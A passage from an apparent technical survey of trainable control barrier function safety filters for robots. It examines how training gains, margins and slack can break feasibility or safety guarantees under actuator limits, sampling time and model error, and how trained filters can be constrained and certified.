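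This example also shows why a larger last gain can be dangerous even though it never makes the constraint stricter inside the protected set. The larger gain makes the QP easier to solve at the current state, but it lets the vehicle reach states where the QP has no solution.

### Simulations with limited acceleration

Kim simulated a robot with a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² among ten round obstacles. Kim set both gains to the same fixed value and ran 100 trials for each combination of gain and top speed. The table shows the share of trials that ended in a collision.

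| Both gains | Top speed 1 m/s | Top speed 3 m/s | Top speed 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 17% | 68% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 82% | 74% |

Higher gains led to many more collisions. Weak brakes are probably not the only reason, because a robot moving at 1 m/s can stop within 10 cm, yet half of the trials with that top speed failed at gains of 5. Conflicts between obstacles or the simulation's time steps may have contributed. The QP became infeasible in at most 8% of trials, so counting only solver failures would have missed most of the collisions. Kim also warns that the zeros in the table do not prove that the lower gains are valid.

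The same tests on a robot that controls its velocity directly produced no collisions with any gain from 1 to 5. A simple rule that only required the next state to be safe also prevented collisions. With acceleration control, a similar rule led to collisions in 87 to 93% of trials. A velocity-controlled robot can always stop at once, so experiments on such robots, including those by Chen and colleagues, cannot show whether training has raised the gains too high for a machine with inertia.

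Moving obstacles can make the constraints impossible to meet even for a velocity-controlled robot. In Kim's tests with 20 moving obstacles, a filter with fixed parameters reduced collisions from 19.4% to 10.8% of episodes. For a policy that had also been rewarded for respecting the barrier constraint, the filter reduced collisions from 15.6% to 9.8%. Kim attributes the remaining collisions to constraints that conflict when the controls are limited, and to errors from running the filter in discrete time steps.

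### What slack does to the guarantee

For the vehicle, the barrier constraint with slack s is

psi1' ≥ -p2 psi1 - s.

While psi1 is positive, adding slack s to the constraint has the same effect as raising the last gain from p2 to p2 + s/psi1. At psi1 = 0, no gain can have that effect, and any positive slack lets the vehicle leave the protected set. The invariance theorem therefore holds only while the slack is zero. If the slack never exceeds S, the vehicle can go up to S/(p1 p2) past the wall. With both gains at 0.7, a constant slack of 1 m/s² is enough to take it 2 m past the wall.

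Ma and colleagues remove the slack after training. If the trained gains still need slack in some environment, the filter's QP has no solution there, and the robot needs a separate rule for choosing its action. The QP also has no actuator limits, so the simulated robots can brake as hard as the filter requires. Low slack in training is therefore not evidence that the gains will work on real robots, whose braking is limited.

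Dzhumageldyev and colleagues keep the slack during operation because, with limited controls, they cannot guarantee that the planner will find a solution at every later step. Both the planner's objective and the training objective penalize slack. Slack in a later planned step means that the current plan breaks the constraint, but the controller plans again after every step, and the next plan may avoid the violation. Slack in the first planned step takes effect immediately because the controller carries out that step before planning again.

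Vamsi and colleagues make the actuator limits strict and allow slack only in the barrier constraints. Their QP therefore always has a solution, and the solver found one at all 74,590 steps they recorded. This does not show that the vehicle was safe at those steps, because the slack allows solutions that violate the barrier constraints.

They compared this design with SABLAS, a method by Qin and colleagues (2022) that trains the policy and the filter together and treats both safety and actuator limits as penalties in the loss:

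| Method | Safety rate | Runs within the actuator limits | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits, slack in the barrier constraints | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| SABLAS, with penalties in training | 98.5% | 53% | 89% |

SABLAS broke the actuator limits in almost half of the runs, because its training allowed violations in exchange for better task performance. Enforcing the limits strictly prevented the violations, but the robot reached its goal less often.

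### Training for feasibility as well as the task

Liu and colleagues try to train gains that keep the QP solvable in tasks with deadlines. In the first experiment, a robot under acceleration control has to reach one region within 2 seconds and another between seconds 2 and 5, while avoiding two obstacles throughout.

The method turns each deadline into a barrier constraint by adding a term that falls over time. Suppose a robot starts 4 m outside a region that it must reach within 2 seconds, so h starts at -4. The sum h + 4.2 - 2.2t then starts at 0.2. If the filter keeps this sum nonnegative, h is at least 0.2 after 2 seconds, which means the robot is inside the region.

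Three networks supply the numbers for the QP:

- InitNet runs once, before the robot moves. From the starting state, it computes the time-dependent terms and the initial gains, which are high enough to put that state inside every set of the chain.
- RefNet runs at every step and outputs the nominal control. It can also output the cost matrix, although the experiments use the identity.
- BarrierNet also runs at every step. It computes the current gains, and its last layer solves the QP.

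Training maximizes a combined margin minus a small penalty on effort. The margin covers how well the run satisfies the task, how far the controls stay within their limits, and how far psi1 stays above zero for each active constraint. It combines the lowest of these values with an average of them all, so that the result is positive only if every requirement holds. The average lets every requirement contribute to the training signal, not just the worst one. But the formula compares distances, speeds and accelerations directly, so a change of units can change which requirement training improves most.

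| Controller | Highest average margin in training | Ten test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier layer, gains constant during each run | About 0.45 | Some pass through an obstacle |
| Barrier layer, varying gains | About 0.6 | All satisfy the task |
| Barrier layer, varying gains, feasibility in the loss | About 0.7 | All satisfy the task |

The margin in this table covers only the task and the control limits, so feasibility does not count toward the last controller's margin. The second controller exceeded its control limits at times during training. When the loss included feasibility, the average margin stayed positive throughout. A network without a barrier layer had a lower margin than the two controllers with varying gains at nearly every stage.

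The comparison does not include constant gains trained with feasibility in the loss, so it is unclear whether the gains have to vary to reach a high margin. Training also left the constant gains close to the randomly chosen gains of an untrained filter. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that constant gains limit performance, but it could also mean that training failed to find better ones.

A second experiment used a robot that controls its turning rate and acceleration. All ten runs satisfied the task and stayed within the control limits, but the experiment had no baseline. In another task, the robot had to go back and forth. A RefNet with memory produced smoother controls than one without, and its controls came close to their limits less often.

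In all of these experiments, the QP enforced the control limits only during network initialization. After that, the limits appeared only in the training objective, so they were not strict. Liu and colleagues note that training encourages feasibility but does not guarantee it. Kim calls such controllers safety-informed rather than safe, because training can accept a penalty in exchange for better performance.

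### Why raising the last gain is not enough

Liu and colleagues also prove a feasibility theorem, which for the vehicle means that the QP has a solution whenever psi1 is positive, because a large enough p2 makes the term p2 psi1 outweigh everything else in the constraint. The optimal-decay filter of Zeng and colleagues similarly loosens its constraint until some control satisfies it.

The gain that the theorem relies on has no upper limit. At full braking of 5 m/s², the vehicle can satisfy the constraint only if

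p2 ≥ (p1 v - 5)/psi1.

With p1 = 2 and 10 m to the wall, this gives the following values:

| Speed | psi1 | Lowest p2 that works | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 5 | 5 | 22.5 m |
| 19 m/s | 1 | 33 | 36.1 m |
| 19.9 m/s | 0.1 | 348 | 39.6 m |
| 20 m/s | 0 | None | 40 m |

The required gain grows without bound as psi1 approaches zero. A more serious problem is that the QP can have a solution when a collision is already unavoidable. In the first row, the vehicle travels at 15 m/s and needs 22.5 m to stop but has only 10 m, yet the QP has a solution with a moderate gain of 5. If the vehicle brakes fully from that moment, psi1 reaches zero after 0.21 s, after which the QP has no solution for any p2, and the vehicle hits the wall at 11.2 m/s.

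The theorem avoids this case by assuming that psi1 stays positive throughout the run. This assumes most of what a safety proof has to establish, since brakes that are too weak may be what causes psi1 to reach zero. Kim criticizes this kind of guarantee in general, where the proof assumes that a safe controller exists and then concludes that the system is safe.

A positive psi1 is still useful as a training signal because it keeps the vehicle below its speed limit, but psi1 does not depend on the strength of the brakes. The margin by which full braking satisfies the constraint, 5 - p1 v + p2 psi1, does depend on it. With p1 = 2 and p2 = 1, at 10 m and 15 m/s, psi1 is 5 but this margin is -20, so even full braking cannot satisfy the constraint. In Liu and colleagues' method, the separate margin for control limits has to detect such cases, which it can do only if they occur in the simulated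 runs.

### Keeping the QP solvable over a whole run

A controller is recursively feasible if solving the QP now never leads to a state where the QP has no solution. To train the gains for recursive feasibility, Parwana and Panagou simulate the run with the current gains and check whether the QP has a solution at every step.

If the QP is solvable at every step, the method changes the gains to increase the reward, but only in directions that should keep every step solvable. If the QP fails at some step, the method finds the constraint there that needs the least loosening and changes the gains to loosen it, without making the earlier steps unsolvable. Each successful update lets the system run longer before the QP fails. In an example of a car caught between two vehicles, the updated gains kept the QP solvable for at least as long as before.

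In their second experiment, a robot followed a leader and had to keep it within a range of distances and in view of the robot's camera. The robot updated its gains at every time step, looking up to 30 steps ahead, and earned much higher rewards than it did with constant gains. The reward was a smooth version of the smallest of the three barrier functions, so a higher reward also meant a larger safety margin, which isn't true of most training on a task.

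The method predicts the effect of a new gain by linear approximation, which can be too optimistic. In the braking example with p1 = 0.5, staying inside the set at 10 m requires braking at 2.5 m/s² at the edge of the set, and this value rises by 10 m/s² per unit of p1. The linear estimate therefore allows p1 to rise to 0.75, where it predicts 5 m/s² but the vehicle would need 5.6 m/s². Smaller steps reduce the error. The number of derivatives grows with the square of the number of steps the method looks ahead.

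Parwana and Panagou left to future work the case where actuator limits make the QP infeasible. In their first example, the QP has no solution because two constraints conflict, even though the car can choose any speed.

Later work from Panagou's group deals with actuator limits directly. It builds on input-constrained CBFs, which Agrawal and Panagou introduced in 2021. These functions shrink the safe set to the part where limited controls can keep the system. In *Learning to Refine Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2024), Kim, Kee and Panagou adapt the parameters of such functions while the system runs and take uncertainty into account. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* considers uncertainty from both gaps in what a model has learned and randomness in the system.

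In the braking example, uncertainty about the brakes affects the choice of gain. For the start at 10 m and 5 m/s, the upper limit on p1 is 0.71 if the brakes achieve 5 m/s². If a wet road reduces this to 4 m/s², the limit drops to 0.63, so a gain of 0.7 is no longer safe for every policy. Below 2.5 m/s², no constant gain meets both limits, although the vehicle could still stop in time with only 1.25 m/s². A network trained only on dry roads would not have learned how a wet road changes the limit. More data could fix that, but it would not remove random variation in the brakes from one stop to the next.

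### Building the limits into the barrier function

Instead of restricting the gain, the designer can change the barrier function. For a vehicle that moves towards the wall at speed v, let D be the distance to the wall and

h = D - v²/(2a),

where a is the strongest braking the vehicle can achieve. This is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. At full braking h stays constant, because the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the distance to the wall. The constraint h' ≥ -alpha h therefore has a solution at every state with h ≥ 0, for any positive gain. Training the gain can no longer make the QP infeasible, provided that the brakes really achieve a. The start at 10 m and 8 m/s, for which no constant p1 was suitable, now lies inside the safe set with h = 3.6.

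Most machines have no such simple formula, so researchers learn one. Vamsi and colleagues label training states as safe or unsafe using 22 emergency manoeuvres that account for the actuator limits. They found that 0.34% of states outside the obstacle could no longer avoid a collision at speeds below 1 m/s, rising to 4.37% above 4 m/s. A barrier function based on distance alone would label all those states safe.

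Their filter still failed at 6 m/s, where the front tyres lost grip. The effect of steering on the barrier function changed sign, and the filter steered the car into the wall.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) trains networks on solutions from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which computes the states from which a robot can still avoid a collision. Each network learns only a correction to subtract from the distance to the obstacles, like the stopping distance in the formula above. Because the correction is never negative, the learned safe set cannot include any obstacle that the robot has detected, however inaccurate the network is. But if the correction is too small, the set can still include states where the robot is moving too fast to stop in time.

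## Time steps, model error and the size of margins

Real filters update the control at intervals and use imperfect models, which violates two assumptions of the invariance theorem. Either violation can let h become negative, even if the barrier function accounts for braking strength. Capping the gain and adding a margin to the constraint can prevent this, but training can undo both.

### How high a gain the time step allows

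Suppose the vehicle that controls its own speed measures its distance h from the wall every T seconds. It then drives at the filter's limit, alpha h, until the next measurement. In one step it covers a distance of alpha T h, which leaves

(1 - alpha T)h.

With T = 0.1 s, a gain of 8 leaves 0.2h after one step, and a gain of 10 takes the vehicle exactly to the wall. A gain of 12 gives -0.2h, so a vehicle that starts the step 1 m from the wall ends 20 cm past it. The vehicle stays on the safe side only if alpha T is at most 1.

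This matches the discrete-time rule that the decay rate gamma must satisfy 0 < gamma ≤ 1, with gamma = alpha T. Dzhumageldyev and colleagues give the general rule that a discrete-time class-K function must never exceed h. For a continuous-time function that the computer evaluates every T seconds, this means T alpha(h) ≤ h. A trained class-K network satisfies this condition if its slope never exceeds 1/T. A square-root function violates it within 1 cm of the wall when T = 0.1 s.

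The overshoot also depends on the policy. If the policy never commands more than 4 m/s, the vehicle covers at most 40 cm per step. With a gain of 12, the filter intervenes only within 33 cm of the wall, and the vehicle ends up at most 6.7 cm past it.

In a chain of constraints, both gains have an upper limit. A vehicle that is controlled through its acceleration and is moving towards the wall stays within its speed limit, v ≤ p1 h, from one update to the next if p2 T(1 + p1 T/2) ≤ 1. If p1 T ≤ 2 as well, it cannot reach the wall. With T = 0.1 s and p1 = 2, p2 can be at most about 9.1.

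These limits depend on the update rate of the real machine, which may be slower than the simulator's. A gain of 60 leaves 0.4h per step in a simulator that runs 100 steps per second. On a robot that updates its filter 50 times per second, the same gain gives -0.2h. If the policy limits the update rate, the filter can run faster. Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, suggest holding the policy's command constant and solving the QP more often.

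### Curved boundaries and margins between updates

At a straight wall, h' stays constant as long as the control does, but in most systems it changes during the step. For example, suppose a robot controls its velocity and must stay inside a circular arena with a radius of 5 m. If it drives along the edge at 2 m/s, h' is zero, so the robot meets the barrier constraint whatever the gain. But it moves in a straight line until the next update, which puts it 4 mm outside after 0.1 s, or 10 cm outside after 0.5 s.

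Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, add a margin that covers this change. The least conservative of their conditions is

h' ≥ -(gamma/T)h + ηT/2,

where gamma is above 0 and at most 1, and η is the fastest rate at which h' can fall during a step. If h_k is the value at the last update, then h at a time τ later is at least

(1 - gamma τ/T)h_k + ητ(T - τ)/2.

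Neither term is negative for any τ between 0 and T, so the system stays safe both at and between updates. The gain is gamma/T, so it has the same cap of 1/T as at the wall, and the curvature adds only the margin. Near the edge of the arena, η is about 0.8 m/s², so the margin is 0.04 m/s for T = 0.1 s. With a gain of 10, the robot has to stop moving outward 4 mm before the edge.

Earlier conditions are stricter than safety requires, because they keep the continuous-time constraint satisfied at every instant between updates. For the vehicle at the wall with a top speed of 4 m/s, such a condition needs a margin of 0.4 alpha, so the vehicle stops 0.4 m short of the wall at any gain. The newer condition needs no margin if the gain is at most 10.

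Breeden and colleagues compare the conditions by how much of the safe set they make inaccessible. The table shows the smallest possible loss of the safe set, measured in h, for a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle with a radius of 10 units.

| Basis of the margin | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 | T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier exponential bound on motion per step | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
| Top speed times the step length | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
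| Largest change in the constraint within a step | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0053 |
| Fastest fall of h' (the condition above) | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

A step ten times shorter reduces the loss 100-fold for the last condition, but only 10-fold for the two above it. In a simulation with a corridor 0.3 units wide, the robot got through only with the last condition. Breeden and colleagues also prove that some control always satisfies this condition if the step is short enough and the actuators can always meet a slightly stricter constraint than the continuous-time one.

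*CBF-RL* takes the opposite approach and adds no margin. For robots that control their velocity directly, its theorem bounds h at the k-th update by

h_k ≥ (1 - alpha T)^k h_0 - μ/(alpha T),

provided that alpha T is above 0 and at most 1. Here μ is the largest error from treating h as a straight line over one step. In the arena μ is about 4 mm, so the robot can end up 4 mm outside with a gain of 10 and 2 cm outside with a gain of 2. The outward errors add up until the filter's inward correction balances them, and a lower gain corrects more weakly.

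The last term approaches zero as the steps get shorter, because μ shrinks faster than T. *CBF-RL* considers steps of up to about 0.01 s short enough in practice and trains its humanoid with steps of 0.005 s. Its bound allows small violations and applies only at the update times. Violations can also occur between updates, as when BarrierNet's merging cars dipped below their required gap.

### An unknown push towards the wall

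Model error can cause violations however short the steps are. Suppose something the model leaves out, such as wind or a slope, pushes the vehicle towards the wall at up to 0.5 m/s. With a margin d, the filter limits the commanded speed to alpha h - d. If the policy always asks for more and the push stays at its maximum, the vehicle settles where

h = (d - 0.5)/alpha.

| Margin d | Gain 0.5 | Gain 2 |
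|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m past the boundary | 0.25 m past |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.5 m past | 0.125 m past |
| 0.5 m/s | Never crosses | Never crosses |

A margin of 0.5 m/s keeps the vehicle safe with either gain. If training reduces the margin to 0.25 m/s, the vehicle crosses the boundary again. It goes less far past the boundary with the higher gain, as in the earlier example with steady wind, even though the higher gain is less cautious inside the safe set.

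A higher gain therefore helps if the boundary is a painted line with free space behind it, but if it is a concrete wall, the vehicle hits it at 0.5 m/s with either gain. Updating every 0.1 s also caps the gain at 10, which still leaves the vehicle 5 cm past the line. A class-K network that is flat for negative h would not stop the drift.

Some designers move the boundary inward by a buffer c instead of adding a margin to the constraint. The speed limit becomes alpha(h - c), which is equivalent to a margin of alpha c. With a gain of 2, a buffer of 0.25 m gives a margin of 0.5 m/s, which exactly covers the push. If training then lowers the gain to 0.5, perhaps because the loss penalizes effort, the margin shrinks to 0.125 m/s and the vehicle settles 0.75 m past the boundary. A trainable gain is therefore safer with a fixed margin than with a fixed buffer.

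Some model errors need no margin. Xu and colleagues show that the safe set stays invariant if the disturbance goes to zero at the boundary. For example, if the filter commands a speed of alpha h and the motor delivers 10% more, the vehicle moves at 1.1 alpha h, which is still zero at the wall.

*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) defines a weaker guarantee for disturbances that do not fade. A set is input-to-state safe if a slightly larger set stays invariant, and how much larger depends on the size of the disturbance. If the push on the vehicle is at most e and the margin d is smaller than e, the larger set extends (e - d)/alpha past the boundary.

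The margins needed for time steps and model error are added together. Including a push of up to e in Breeden and colleagues' derivation gives a margin of at least e + ηT/2 and a gain of at most 1/T. With a push of 0.5 m/s and steps of 0.1 s, the robot in the arena needs a margin of about 0.55 m/s, of which 0.5 m/s is for the push.

### Margins that act near the boundary

A constant margin lowers the vehicle's speed limit everywhere. With a gain of 0.5 and a margin of 0.5 m/s, the limit 4 m from the wall is 1.5 m/s instead of 2 m/s. In continuous time, safety depends only on the margin at the boundary. A margin of 0.5e^(-h) is still 0.5 m/s at the wall but raises the limit at 4 m to 1.99 m/s.

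*Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) develops a filter whose margin varies with the distance to the boundary. The designer can tune it to keep the guaranteed set close to the original safe set without losing much performance. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) tests such a filter on a simulated pendulum with disturbances. Without a margin, the pendulum left the safe set. Two settings of the tunable filter guaranteed the same set, slightly larger than the original safe set, but one let the pendulum come closer to the boundary. Training could make this filter less conservative without weakening its guarantee if it moved only between settings that guarantee the same set.

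These margins require a known limit on the disturbance. *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement with a reciprocal term that creates a buffer zone near the boundary. Such a term could limit the vehicle's speed to 2h - 0.1/h. A push of 0.5 m/s would then bring the vehicle to 13 cm from the wall, and a push of 5 m/s would bring it to 2 cm, but neither would take it across.

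But this requires a vehicle that can back away at 5 m/s and a filter that updates very quickly. At 2 cm, the slope of this speed limit is about 250 per second, while a time step of 0.1 s allows a slope of at most 10 per second. The filter needs no limit on the disturbance in continuous time, but it does need one when a computer updates it at intervals.

### Estimating the disturbance while the policy learns

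Emam and colleagues estimate the disturbance during reinforcement learning. After each step, they compare the robot's motion with the model's prediction and fit Gaussian processes, which predict both a value and its uncertainty, to the difference. For each component of the state, they take the predicted mean plus or minus k standard deviations as the range of possible disturbances. The filter enforces the barrier constraint for the worst combination of disturbances in these ranges.

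If the estimate for the push on the vehicle is 0.3 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.1, then k = 2 gives a margin of 0.5 m/s. Once more data reduces the standard deviation to 0.02, the margin falls to 0.34 m/s and the filter becomes less conservative. The reward changes only the policy, by backpropagation through the filter. It can affect the margin only indirectly, through the policy's influence on where the robot collects data.

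Emam and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot on a simulated slope and on a car in the middle of a line of five. The other cars responded 10% more strongly to their controls than the model assumed. They report no safety violations during training. However, all the methods they compared used the same robust filter, so the experiments do not show whether the robots would have been safe without the margin.

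The guarantee is also weaker than a fixed bound. Two standard deviations give 95.5% confidence at a single state, not over a whole run. The filter's constraint also has a slack term with a quadratic penalty, so the filter can violate the constraint even when the estimate is right.

*CBF-RL* instead exposes the policy to random disturbances in training. With disturbances scaled to 20% of the robot's top speed, the policy with its filter reached the goal in 99.0% of 1,000 test environments, the same rate as without disturbances. With the filter switched off, the rate was 91.7% with disturbances and 92.7% without. The disturbances follow a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so no finite margin could cover them all.

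### Shrinking the safe set by an error bound

A Gaussian process can also provide a strict error bound instead of a confidence range. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems*, use such a bound, e, to shrink the safe set. They also tighten the constraint by a separate amount, and a positive parameter ε divides the work between the two. For the vehicle that controls its speed, the total margin comes to

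1/ε + εe²/4.

The first term tightens the constraint and the second comes from shrinking the set. With e = 0.5, the total is 0.5 m/s for ε = 4 and about 1.06 m/s for ε = 1 or ε = 16. No positive ε makes the total smaller than e. One could therefore train ε on a task loss without losing the guarantee, as long as e stays fixed, although the paper uses a hand-picked ε.

In a chain of constraints, the designer can also choose which set to shrink. If a robot arm needs its full workspace, the designer can keep the original position limit and tighten the speed limit. A larger ε makes the QP easier to solve but shrinks the safe set more.

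The researchers simulated a seven-joint arm that had to avoid a small sphere, with a 20% error in some of the model's force terms. The new filter kept the arm safe, but an ordinary higher-order CBF filter did not. A robust filter that covered the whole error in the constraint was less conservative but exceeded the control limit on one joint. A large margin can thus require more control than the actuators can supply.

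The error bound assumes a numerical limit on how irregular the disturbance can be, and this limit must be known in advance. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues suggest estimating it from data. If the estimate is too low, e is too small and the safety proof no longer applies.

*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* learns both the model and the barrier function h, so a steep barrier network would amplify errors in the model's predictions. The researchers therefore use an architecture that limits the slope of h to 1, so that an error of 2 cm in the predicted position changes h by at most 0.02. They prove that the real system meets the barrier condition if the learned model meets it with a margin of at least the slope limit times the sum of the errors in the predicted mean and spread of the next state.

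Their training loss for h rewards such spare room at the states the robot has visited, but it cannot ensure it elsewhere. Even with enough room everywhere, noise in the system means they can only bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps. This bound depends on the initial h multiplied by κ^K, where K is the number of steps and κ is 0.95 in their experiments. Their path-following runs last 1,000 steps, and 0.95^1000 is about 5 × 10⁻²³, so the bound on the probability of failure is practically 1 for a full run and can be useful only over much shorter periods.

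### What each kind of margin guarantees

If a margin is fitted to prediction errors, its size depends on how wrong the model is. If it is fitted to task loss, its size depends on how much a looser filter improves task performance.

| Source of the margin | What it relies on | Guarantee for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Known limit on the push | The limit is correct | h never turns negative |
| Strict error bound from data | Correct assumptions about the disturbance and the measurement noise | h never turns negative |
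| Confidence range from data | A well-calibrated statistical model | The margin covers the push with the stated confidence at each state |
| Share of observed errors | New errors resemble the recorded ones | The margin covers that share of errors |
| Task loss | Nothing about the model error | None, unless a separate limit e on the push is known |

If a separate limit e on the model error is known, a margin d trained on the task still supports input-to-state safety, so the vehicle goes at most (e - d)/alpha past the boundary. For e = 0.5, alpha = 2 and a trained margin of 0.25, that distance is 0.125 m. This may be acceptable for a robot with some free space around it, but someone has to measure e first.

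A task loss can produce a useful margin if the simulator includes the push and the loss heavily penalizes crossing the boundary. The margin then fits the simulator's disturbances. If these reach only 0.2 m/s, a margin above 0.2 m/s brings no benefit in training. With a margin of 0.2 m/s and a gain of 2, a vehicle facing a real push of 0.5 m/s would settle 0.15 m past the boundary.

Margins fitted to prediction errors can also become outdated, as Kushwaha and Biron's fixed margin did when they trained new policies. The error therefore has to be estimated under the policy the machine will use.

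End-to-end training adds another risk if the reward can change the model. The general planning method that Dzhumageldyev and colleagues build on allows this, although their controllers keep the model fixed. A model trained on task cost may learn to predict a weaker push only because that makes the planner drive faster. The model and its error estimate should therefore learn only from measured motion, and the task loss should adjust at most the extra margin above e.

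## Keeping parameters in range and checking the trained filter

Before training, the designer has to decide which parameters the task loss may change. The loss must not change the parts of the filter that describe the machine and its surroundings. It may change gains and decay rates within limits, and may freely change parameters that only affect which allowed control is chosen.

| Quantity | May the task loss change it? | Reason |
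|---|---|---|
| Barrier function h and its safe set | No | Moving the boundary can make unsafe states count as safe |
| Actuator limits | No | Training cannot make the brakes stronger |
| System model and the margin e for its errors | No | Only measured motion shows how wrong the model is |
| Slack weight on a barrier constraint | No | A lower weight makes violations cheaper |
| Extra margin above e | Within limits | It may shrink to zero but not below |
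| Gains and decay rates | Within limits | Low values can exclude the starting state, and high ones can demand too much of the brakes or the update rate |
| Nominal control | Freely | The filter corrects it where necessary |
| Cost matrix H | Freely, if it stays positive definite | It only affects which allowed control the filter picks |

### Output layers and projected updates

An ordinary gradient step ignores limits, so the training program has to enforce them. Take the vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s² and starts 10 m from the wall at 5 m/s, for which p1 must stay between 0.5 and 0.71. If a network computes the gain, a scaled sigmoid in its last layer enforces both limits:

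p1 = 0.5 + 0.21 sigmoid(n),

where n is the raw output. No change to the network's weights can then produce a gain outside the range. The program can also compute new limits for each run, which are v/D and √(a/D) for a start at distance D and speed v with maximum braking a. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, the program has to reject the start or use a different controller.

The sigmoid flattens towards its ends. At 99% of its range, its slope is only 4% of the slope in the middle. A gain that training has pushed close to its cap therefore comes down slowly, even when a lower value would reduce the loss.

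Projection avoids this problem. The program takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the parameters to the nearest allowed point. Dzhumageldyev and colleagues propose doing this with a small QP after each step of Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. If every parameter has its own lower and upper limit, projection simply clips each one to its limits. For example, if p1 has an upper limit of 0.71, a step that would take it from 0.65 to 0.77 ends at 0.71.

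Projection works well when the gains are trained directly. It is much less useful when a network computes the gains, because limiting the network's weights gives little control over its outputs. In that case, the network needs a bounded output layer.

### Robust safe gradient flow

Some allowed parameter ranges are hard to project onto. Chen and colleagues train a linear nominal controller that must remain stabilizing, meaning that without the filter it would always bring the system to its goal. Projecting onto the set of such controllers would require a computationally heavy optimization over matrices at every update.

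They instead write each requirement as an inequality C_i(θ) ≤ 0, where θ contains all the trained parameters. For the gain alpha, C is ε0 - alpha, where ε0 is a small positive number. A symmetric matrix is positive definite exactly when the determinants of its upper-left blocks are all positive, so the matrix requirements can also be written as ordinary inequalities. A system with two states and two controls needs seven inequalities.

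The training method, robust safe gradient flow, finds the new parameters y from the current ones θ_k by solving

minimise ∇ℓ(θ_k)ᵀ(y - θ_k) + ||y - θ_k||²/(2δ)

subject to ρ C_i(θ_k) + ∇C_i(θ_k)ᵀ(y - θ_k) + ||y - θ_k||²/(2δ) ≤ 0 for every i.

Here ℓ is the task loss, δ is the step size and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Without the constraints, the solution would be an ordinary gradient step of size δ. The constraints restrict how much of the remaining distance to each limit a single update can cover.

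Chen and colleagues prove that if training starts with legal parameters and δ is small enough, the parameters stay legal after every update. How small δ has to be for this depends on how strongly the functions C_i curve. The proof shows that each update satisfies

-C_i(θ_(k+1)) ≥ (1 - ρ)(-C_i(θ_k)).

This is the discrete-time barrier constraint with -C_i in place of h and ρ as the decay rate. Training therefore keeps the parameters in their legal range the same way the filter keeps the state in the safe set.

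Chen and colleagues estimate the loss gradient from a random sample of starting points, but the parameters stay legal however inaccurate the estimate is. Errors in the gradient affect only how close training gets to an optimum. Training can also stop at any time and leave a filter with legal parameters. If the parameters start slightly outside the legal range and the optimization above has a solution there, the updates bring them back into range.

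The disadvantage is that parameters move slowly near a limit. In the braking example, with p1 = 0.65, a cap of 0.71, δ = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, one update raises p1 only to 0.653, whereas projection raises it straight to 0.71.

Chen and colleagues bound alpha only from below, so training could raise it above 1/T, the upper limit set by the time step T. In their simulations T is 0.02 s, so the limit would be 50. Enforcing it takes one more inequality, alpha - 1/T ≤ 0, and the proof still applies. The method can also handle limits that link several parameters, such as p2 T(1 + p1 T/2) ≤ 1 for a chain of two constraints, which separate limits on p1 and p2 cannot express exactly.

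### Certifying the barrier condition

Limits on the parameters help only if they are correct. A short calculation gives the correct limits for the vehicle at the wall, but most machines are too complicated for that, so someone has to verify that the trained filter's barrier function is valid with the real actuator limits.

With relative degree one, a certificate for the lowest allowed gain also covers all higher gains, even if a network chooses a different gain at every state. Inside the safe set, the term alpha h grows with alpha, so a control that satisfies the constraint at one gain also satisfies it at any higher gain. The same is true of the last gain in a chain, but not of the earlier gains, because changing them changes the protected set. The upper limit that the time step places on the gain still has to be checked separately.

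*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for certifying barrier functions that are neural networks. The method divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. In each region, it computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its gradient and the system's dynamics. If the bounds show that the barrier condition holds throughout the region, the region passes. If they show that the condition fails somewhere, the barrier function is invalid. Otherwise, the method splits the region along its longest edge and checks each part.

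The method certified all six of its test networks. It took 1.7 and 5.8 s on two of them, while dReal, a general solver for nonlinear logical formulas, took 635 and 1,820 s. dReal ran out of time on two others. However, only two of the six systems have a control input, and the larger of these is a cart carrying a pole, with a force limit of 10 N.

Another approach is to test the condition at many sample points and use a limit on how fast it can change between them. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, use fewer samples by placing them farther apart in regions away from the boundary, where the condition holds by a wider margin. In their example, with a certified decay rate of 0.8, every state at the edge of the safe set must lie within about 0.004 of a sample, but where h = 1 a distance of 0.22 is enough. This reduced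 the number of samples from 2.1 million to about 112,000.

Allowing a wider range of decay rates in training requires more checking. Certifying a rate of 0.4 took 274,000 samples. That certificate would cover any trained rate from 0.4 to 1, while the one for 0.8 covers only rates from 0.8 to 1.

The result depends on a constant that limits how fast the controlled system's next state can change with its current state. Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest estimating this constant from pairs of samples, which can only give a lower bound. If the true constant is higher, the samples are too far apart and the certificate may be wrong.

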